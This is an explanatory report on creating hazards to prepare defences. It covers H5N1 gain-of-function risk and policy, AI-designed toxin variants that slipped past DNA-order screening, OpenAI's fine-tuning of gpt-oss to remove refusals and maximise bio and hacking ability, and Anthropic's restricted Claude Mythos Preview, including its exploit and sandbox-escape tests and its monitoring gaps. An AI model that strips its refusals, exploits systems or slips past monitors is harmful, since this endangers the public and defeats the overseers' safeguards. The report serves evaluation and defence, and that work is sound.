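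In practice, the safeguards may fail together. If someone mislabels a dangerous sample as harmless, colleagues may handle it without the special cabinet, the protective clothing or the medical checks. The chance that a risk calculation contains a mistake is also much larger than one in 33 billion. Fouchier's complaint was reasonable, because the average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, but nobody could have been nearly as certain as his figure implies.

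The accident record doesn't settle the matter either. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to other people. This is reassuring about the agents those laboratories handled, but some of them, such as anthrax, rarely spread between people. Even if each infection had a one-in-five chance of spreading, there would be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 did.

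NIH later paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the research. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives Gryphon's estimate as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident anywhere in the United States would cause a global pandemic.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, laboratory records | One laboratory for a year | 0.01% to 0.1% |
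| Lipsitch and Inglesby, institute records | One worker for a year | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Gryphon Scientific | All such research in the US for a year | 0.002% to 0.1% |
| Fouchier | His own research for a year | 0.000000003% |

Gryphon's figures are lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and the gap is larger than it looks because Gryphon's cover a whole country. But even Gryphon's lowest figure is about 660,000 times Fouchier's, and the United States had far too few of these laboratories to explain the difference.

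Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse, which Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation leaves out, to be about as serious a risk as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubles Gryphon's estimate. It then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research happens in the United States, and arrives at a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

### What the results were good for

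The greater the risk, the greater the benefit needed to justify the work. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates of the risk, a laboratory would have to save between 200 and 1.4 million lives a year on average. A slightly earlier vaccine could easily save 200. If Fouchier's much lower estimate was right, almost any benefit would be enough.

The results could save lives through monitoring only if they changed a decision, a condition called the conversion premise. Someone had to collect a virus from a bird or a patient, read its genes in time and recognise a worrying mutation. An authority then had to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as order a vaccine.

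The research on mutations did have practical uses. In 2012, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published an inventory of H5N1 genetic changes that laboratories should watch for. Defenders of the experiments also cite Cambodia in 2013, where such changes were found in viruses from patients and contributed to a decision to prepare a candidate vaccine strain. This is probably the best example in this case of turning dangerous research into a defence. However, Cambodia also had an unusual number of human infections that year, which was a good reason to prepare a vaccine strain regardless of the mutations.

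Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They interpret it as setting a stricter test than whether the results were useful: an experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only if its humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and no safer method could provide them. The Code was written for research participants, while a pandemic would mostly kill people who had never heard of the experiment. If anything, this strengthens the objection, because those people have had no chance to refuse.

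Safer methods existed for much of the work. Researchers could compare the genes of natural strains that had infected people with those of strains that had not, or study single viral proteins without making a virus that spreads. These methods can identify many of the same warning signs. They also avoid a problem with the 2011 results. A mutation that matters in one strain may have little effect in another, so a list of mutations drawn from a few laboratory viruses can mislead people who rely on it.

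Safer methods could not show that a complete H5N1 virus could spread through the air between mammals. Some virologists had doubted this, and the experiments gave them a strong reason to change their minds. This gain in knowledge is the best argument for having done the work. But governments were already monitoring H5N1 and stockpiling vaccines against it, so it is unclear how much more they did once they knew. *A Plea for Caution* also pointed out that the benefit depended on an unlikely event, a natural pandemic of this particular virus, while the risk would continue every year that laboratories kept the strain.

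Experts still disagree about whether to make a pathogen in order to prepare for it. When the American government announced a ban in the summer of 2026, Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that infectious disease specialists warned that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

### From pause to prohibition

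In the 2011 case, the researchers and their funder decided to make the viruses before most people knew anyone was considering it. American policymakers have since tried repeatedly to give others a say in such decisions.

The White House paused funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Gryphon's study was part of the review that followed. The review ended in 2017 with new White House guidance, as Ritterson and Casagrande describe in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017). Under the resulting framework, a panel in the health department had to examine proposals likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens before NIH could fund them. One condition was that no equally effective and safer method was available, which is close to Lipsitch and Galvani's test. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017.

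A broader policy followed in 2024, and NIH planned to apply it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research and required a replacement policy. NIH refused applications for such research with due dates after 7 May, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June, it told everyone it funded to check their projects against the new definition.

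The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. Research that might achieve one of these outcomes can receive federal funding only after an independent body reviews it and recommends funding. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

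In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of the research, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and understood it to ban experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Lipsitch was less satisfied, although he had long wanted stricter rules. A Chinese article on the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that he considers the policy's effects very uncertain and thinks it could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the same publication that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The article gives some support to the worry about strictness, reporting that about half of 40 projects the government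 had paused since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The new system was still incomplete in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements, and gives federal agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. (The policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another.) Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers that month to watch for the guidance.

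This kind of public control answers part of the accountability objection, because officials and outside reviewers now have a say before the work starts. But it depends almost entirely on who funds the research. The American government had influence over Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam because American money supported it. The 2026 policy encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, but stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation, according to the policy. It also does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved, though the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology with AI.

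## Two controlled tests in 2025: DNA-order screening and OpenAI's gpt-oss models

The bird flu researchers had to make a live virus to find out whether it could spread. In 2025, two teams published tests in which they deliberately created a hazard but kept it inside a computer. A group led by Microsoft used AI to disguise toxins, to see whether DNA manufacturers would notice. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained one of its models to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original for download.

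### Disguised toxins

A biologist can order a gene from a DNA manufacturer, which may ship it within days. The industry has accepted since at least 2010 that it should check both the customer and the order. Most manufacturers use software that compares the ordered sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. This catches an order that copies a known toxin's gene, but it may miss one for a protein that has a different sequence and does the same harm.

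In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann needed an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI software to generate thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. The alterations changed the protein's sequence but were meant to preserve its shape, which largely determines what a protein does. Horvitz recounts in a Microsoft Research podcast that two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the altered versions through their screening software, which missed them.

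Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated about 76,000 variants. They then used computer predictions to pick the variants most likely to keep working.

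The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins. They flagged far fewer of the variants, and in some cases a tool caught barely any of the most worrying ones. After software updates, about 3% of variants still got through. An attacker would struggle to use that 3%, because they would not know which variants worked, and a single flagged sequence should lead the manufacturer to examine the whole order.

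The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. A later laboratory study tested the same approach with harmless proteins. Its results suggested that current design software may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the updated screening. The original flaw may therefore have been less dangerous than the number of variants suggests.

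In this test, unlike in the build-first argument, Microsoft had no lead in the capability itself, because the design software was already public. Its head start was knowing about the weakness before attackers did and having contacts at the companies that could fix it.

### Ten months of confidential work

Horvitz's group treated the weakness as a zero-day and kept it secret while working on a fix. Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a first fix within one or two weeks. The team then checked whether a fix for disguised ricin also worked for other proteins. Around July 2024, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the weakness and the fix. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* puts the confidential period at ten months.

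The team also had to decide whom to tell during those months. Jacob Beal, who worked on the fix at the screening-software maker RTX BBN, says in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours could join, because telling them revealed little.

Most of the time spent on defence therefore came after a first fix existed. Meanwhile, an attacker could have had the same idea and used the same public software, and manufacturers outside the group had no warning. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to order malicious proteins. That makes the delay look reasonable, although a record of flagged orders omits any that the software missed.

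Publication took even longer. The team released a cautious preliminary version in December 2024, and reviewers for the journal *Science* then asked for some of the details it had withheld. The solution was to deposit the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, in three tiers:

- the altered sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the tools had flagged
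- the computer code

Applicants need to be affiliated with a recognised institution, or have a good explanation for why they aren't, and give a reason for wanting the material. IBBIS explains its decision to rejected applicants, who can contest it.

Officials in the H5N1 dispute had tried and failed to find a similar way to share details with selected scientists. Finding one was probably easier here because relatively few people build screening software, whereas laboratories in many countries monitor flu.

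### How long the fix may last

Someone could also try to evade screening by ordering a gene in pieces and joining them later. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested this in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), using about 700,000 fragments of 5,505 sequences. Two of the four screening tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 genetic letters. Of the other two, one missed fragments and the other raised false alarms, but both did better after upgrades. American guidelines from 2024 called for detection at 200 letters and recommended 50 by October 2026.

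These are good results, but the team used only variants whose full sequences at least three of the four tools had already flagged. The study therefore gives little information about fragments of variants that most of the tools had missed.

All four tools also depend on some resemblance to a known protein, so they will fail if design software becomes able to produce working proteins with very little resemblance. The alternative is to predict what a sequence does, but Wittmann and colleagues found no such screening system ready for use. Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, who worked on both studies, said the original work "isn't a one-and-done thing", according to HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* gives a more optimistic timescale, suggesting that screening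 may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years, while better protein design gradually weakens it.

Screening also protects only against people who have to go through a manufacturer. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) points out that someone with the right equipment can make an AI-designed protein without one. American policy encouraged equipment makers to check their customers but did not require it. In the simple model, the updates gave a high r, the share of known flaws that someone fixes, but d still depends on how much of the world's DNA production uses them.

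### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The company had trained them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away. Testing the released version therefore gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out by modifying the larger model as such an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Further training cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing the model's abilities. The team then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and released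 neither.

They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also included three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the maliciously trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web access. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of OpenAI's tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

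The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or abandoning promising approaches, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

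OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This contributed to the decision to release the model. If the result had been worrying, OpenAI could still have kept the weights private as a defence, but the test did not show whether the company would have done this.

### Was OpenAI's test good enough?

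METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those. The sixth was to set out clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

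Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3, but without the thresholds they can't tell how far below High it was. The margin may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and o3 had beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests. In July 2025, OpenAI had also begun to treat another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also points out that the imagined attacker does not cover some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

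OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and included no real zero-days, that they used simple tools, and that they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they had OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers would have. They also did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably erred on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

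The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many failures would probably expose someone attacking a live network, but they matter much less to someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer.

The comparison with other open-weight models can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose that each new open-weight model scores 4 points higher than the last on a dangerous-capability test. Each increase would look small, but ten releases would add 40 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and say that developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the increase. They also warn that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level. Open-weight models had become much better at hacking by 2026, so the reassuring result was valid only briefly.

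### Why these tests were manageable

Both teams asked narrow questions that they could answer with a computer. Microsoft's group could check whether a program flagged a sequence, and OpenAI's could compare test scores. Few people had to know the dangerous details. The *Science* paper has 12 authors and OpenAI's study has five.

In both tests, someone could also act on the results. The screening companies could update their software, and OpenAI could withhold its model. A few software updates protected against thousands of disguised toxins. The H5N1 researchers had no comparable way to turn their results into protection.

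Neither test required anyone to reach a new capability first. Microsoft's group used public software, and OpenAI studied a model mostly weaker than one it already offered to customers. The two cases are therefore good evidence for testing existing hazards, but much weaker evidence for racing to create new ones.

### Defending people takes longer

Screening can stop someone from obtaining dangerous DNA, but it can't help once a pathogen is spreading. It is still uncertain whether AI will make such a pathogen more likely. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, a 2026 review, warns that people could misuse design models to create new toxins or make known agents much more potent. Wittmann and colleagues were less alarmed about current tools, which they found largely unable to produce the extremely unfamiliar sequences that would defeat screening. The two assessments are compatible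 because the review describes what the technology could make possible, while Wittmann and colleagues describe what it could do in mid-2026.

The main international target for responding to a new pathogen is the 100 Days Mission, which the United Kingdom launched in 2021. It aims to have vaccines ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling which suggests that vaccines this fast would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths from COVID-19. The actual vaccines took 326 days, which was a record for speed.

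| Task | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First fix for the DNA-screening software | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Confidential work on the full screening fix | About 10 months |
| Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 36 hours |
| First injections in trials of Bundibugyo vaccines | 12 to 13 weeks |
| Developing the first COVID-19 vaccines | 326 days |

The software response took ten months, nearly as long as the vaccine's 326 days. But the team already had a fix and spent most of those months testing it and deciding whom to tell, and a company could then install it as an update. Vaccine developers had to test their product on people before anyone could use it widely, and then health workers had to inject it into billions of people.

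An outbreak in 2026 tested the 100-day target. In May, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola virus. On 25 August, day 100, two vaccines were in the first stage of human trials and researchers were still preparing the larger trial to follow, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Cases and deaths were still rising.

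The developers had important advantages, including more than a decade of research on related viruses. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses of one vaccine within two weeks of receiving the materials. An Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, already existed, but nobody knew whether it worked against Bundibugyo. Officials allocated 20,000 doses to a trial to test this.

Some of the delays were administrative. Laboratories had blood samples from survivors and the tests to analyse them, but they struggled to move samples and arrange agreements between countries. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues conclude that the main barriers to the 100-day target are often operational rather than technical. A better AI model might design a vaccine faster, but saving part of 36 hours makes little difference to a process that takes months. AI could still help in other ways, and the 2026 review of protein design describes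 proteins that could help detect a virus or treat an infection.

If an AI developer gave governments six months' warning that others would be able to make a particular pathogen, a vaccine developed as quickly as the first COVID-19 vaccines would be authorised almost five months too late. If governments met the 100-day target, they would have nearly three months left to vaccinate people, which is still very little time. The developer also may not know which pathogen an attacker would choose.

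For this reason, CEPI recommends preparing for whole families of viruses, with vaccine designs that developers can adapt, factories on standby and agreements for sharing samples. None of this requires a dangerous AI model, although evidence from one might persuade governments to pay for it. But at the start of 2026, IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the 100 Days Mission, reported that budget cuts and the closure of major American programmes had disrupted the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests.

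## Claude Mythos Preview: a model restricted to defenders

Defending software takes less time than defending people. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview was a test of whether a developer could use a head start to defend software.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Signs of unusual ability during training had worried Anthropic enough that it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, something it had not done with any earlier model.

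The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that a draft announcement had been sitting in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two drafts that were identical except for the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The store held close to 3,000 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), an article about a second leak a few days later. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model with selected customers and called it "a step change". In the leaked draft, the company warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

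On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said that it did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new programme that gave selected organisations access. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

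Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for running the model. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. After the credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. (A token is a piece of text, roughly a word.)

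### Whether Anthropic set out to build a hacking model

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model's hacking ability was a by-product of general training. They write that the same improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision also made it better at repairing flaws.

Outsiders cannot verify this, because Anthropic disclosed only that it trained the model on a mixture of public information, public and private datasets, and text from other models. They cannot tell how many of the programming tasks were security problems.

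The ability did appear quickly. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best released model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview, although they may not yet have known what it could do. Defenders who relied on the March statement would have underestimated the new model's ability to exploit flaws.

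The word "deliberately" therefore fits what Anthropic did with the model better than how the model came to exist. The company deliberately trained a stronger general-purpose model, and it could expect such a model to be better at hacking too. Its researchers then deliberately drew out that ability by asking the model to find flaws and write exploits, and the company chose to withhold the model from general release.

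The word "building" fits later models better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that during training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, without weakening related coding abilities. If a developer can limit one skill, then letting another grow strong is partly a choice. Hacking may be harder to limit, because repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. But Anthropic now promotes Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for security engineering, so the company now wants this ability.

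### What the model found

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on real software because it had nearly reached the top score on most of their existing tests, and because it could not have learned about previously unknown flaws in training. They put a program on an isolated computer, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and check possible flaws. They ran multiple copies of the model, each focused on a different file, so that the copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

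In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. In FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

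The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The researchers had nearly a dozen examples of the model combining two, three or four flaws in the kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Even after several thousand scans, the model could not break into Linux over a network, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did break into FreeBSD, another operating system, over a network by using a 17-year-old flaw, with no human help after the initial request.

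When Anthropic published these results, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company could not describe them. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that the company had the report in April. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review the findings. They reviewed a sample of 198 reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

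The improvement was greatest in writing exploits. Anthropic tested whether the models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

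In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the less serious kinds, roughly twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The researchers also gave it 100 known Linux flaws that already had patches. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. If attackers had such a model, system owners would have much less time to install a patch once it was released.

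### Tests by outsiders

The most useful independent evidence comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested AI hacking ability since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, each of which requires breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

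The institute also wanted to test the many consecutive steps that a real attack needs, since a puzzle tests only one skill. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation that represents industrial equipment.

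The model the partners received was more capable than these first results suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some outside tests used an early version of the model, while Project Glasswing participants got a much stronger one. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts when the institute tested it.

The simulations were easier than real attacks because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In another external test, which Anthropic reported in its system card, the model had to escape from a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. It could exploit known weaknesses and configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out when the sandbox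 was up to date and properly configured.

Academics also built harder tests of exploit-writing that spring. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on two of them. ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them far enough to run arbitrary code. No other model did this for any of the flaws with the same tools, though one did it for two flaws with its own special tools.

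The other test, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 flaws. With some of the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws as intended and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, which weakens the evidence, but ExploitBench's designers checked the records of the attempts.

### How much of this was new

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that ability.

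It was much less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious new flaws in the public catalogue was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given defenders up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

Two examples support this doubt. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is weak evidence that those models would have found the flaws unaided. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead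 maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Curl is an unusually hard case because people have examined its code so thoroughly. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model did not discover new types of flaw. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

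In the simple model's terms, Mythos Preview may have raised f, the share of attackers' future flaws that defenders find first, by less than the publicity implied. It helped more with the next stage of defence, confirming that a flaw is real. This also strengthens the case for withholding it. If older models could already find flaws but rarely exploit them, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have given attackers the missing ability to exploit them.

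### Who got access

Anthropic chose its first partners mainly because many people depend on their software. A flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more computers than a flaw in one hospital's booking system, and fixing it once protects all of them.

The contracts allowed partners to use the model only for security work. Automated monitors watched for three kinds of request:

- those that are almost never innocent, such as creating a computer worm
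- those that are sometimes innocent but could do great harm, such as writing an exploit
- those that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws

The monitors did not block any of these, because defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers. A dishonest employee at a partner organisation might therefore have got help with an attack before Anthropic noticed. Restricted access in this first stage depended on choosing trustworthy partners and on those partners' security.

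In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

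This was still a small group. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other AI companies to have models with comparable hacking ability within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### From partners to verified users

On 2 June, Anthropic said that general release would require very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed. A week later, it announced Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general release, and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Fable 5 has filters that block many security requests, including some that defenders would make. Anthropic had tested the safeguards internally and with outside help, and described them as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to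 break. That description is hard to reconcile with its statement a week earlier that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed.

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and the one it got lacked the full hacking ability. The American government later issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to both new models, but by 21 August Anthropic was extending Mythos 5 to more customers.

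Anthropic did this partly by letting people use the model without talking to it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained that customers on Anthropic's business plan could now have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They would receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not ask for an exploit. Anthropic planned to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way, and offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source software.

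On 6 October, the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved users do security work that the filters would otherwise block. The programme had offered a single level of access to less specialised models. It now has three levels, all of which include Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
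|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Existing members of Project Glasswing moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews new applications for this level with the US government. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, attacks that knock services offline and the mass destruction of data, and it normally keeps records of use to check for abuse.

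The first level is a large change from April, when the original programme had about 50 organisations. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply and may have an answer in two days. The researcher gets access to fewer abilities than a professional attack-testing team, but Anthropic has much less information for deciding whether to trust a stranger. It is tightening some technical requirements to compensate. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing, and users can no longer rely on long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy.

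The October launch also showed that Anthropic no longer limited its strongest hacking model to approved users. Anthropic described Opus 5.5, which it sells to the public with filters, as its most capable cyber model yet. Anyone could send Opus 5.5 requests, so public safety depended on its filters working.

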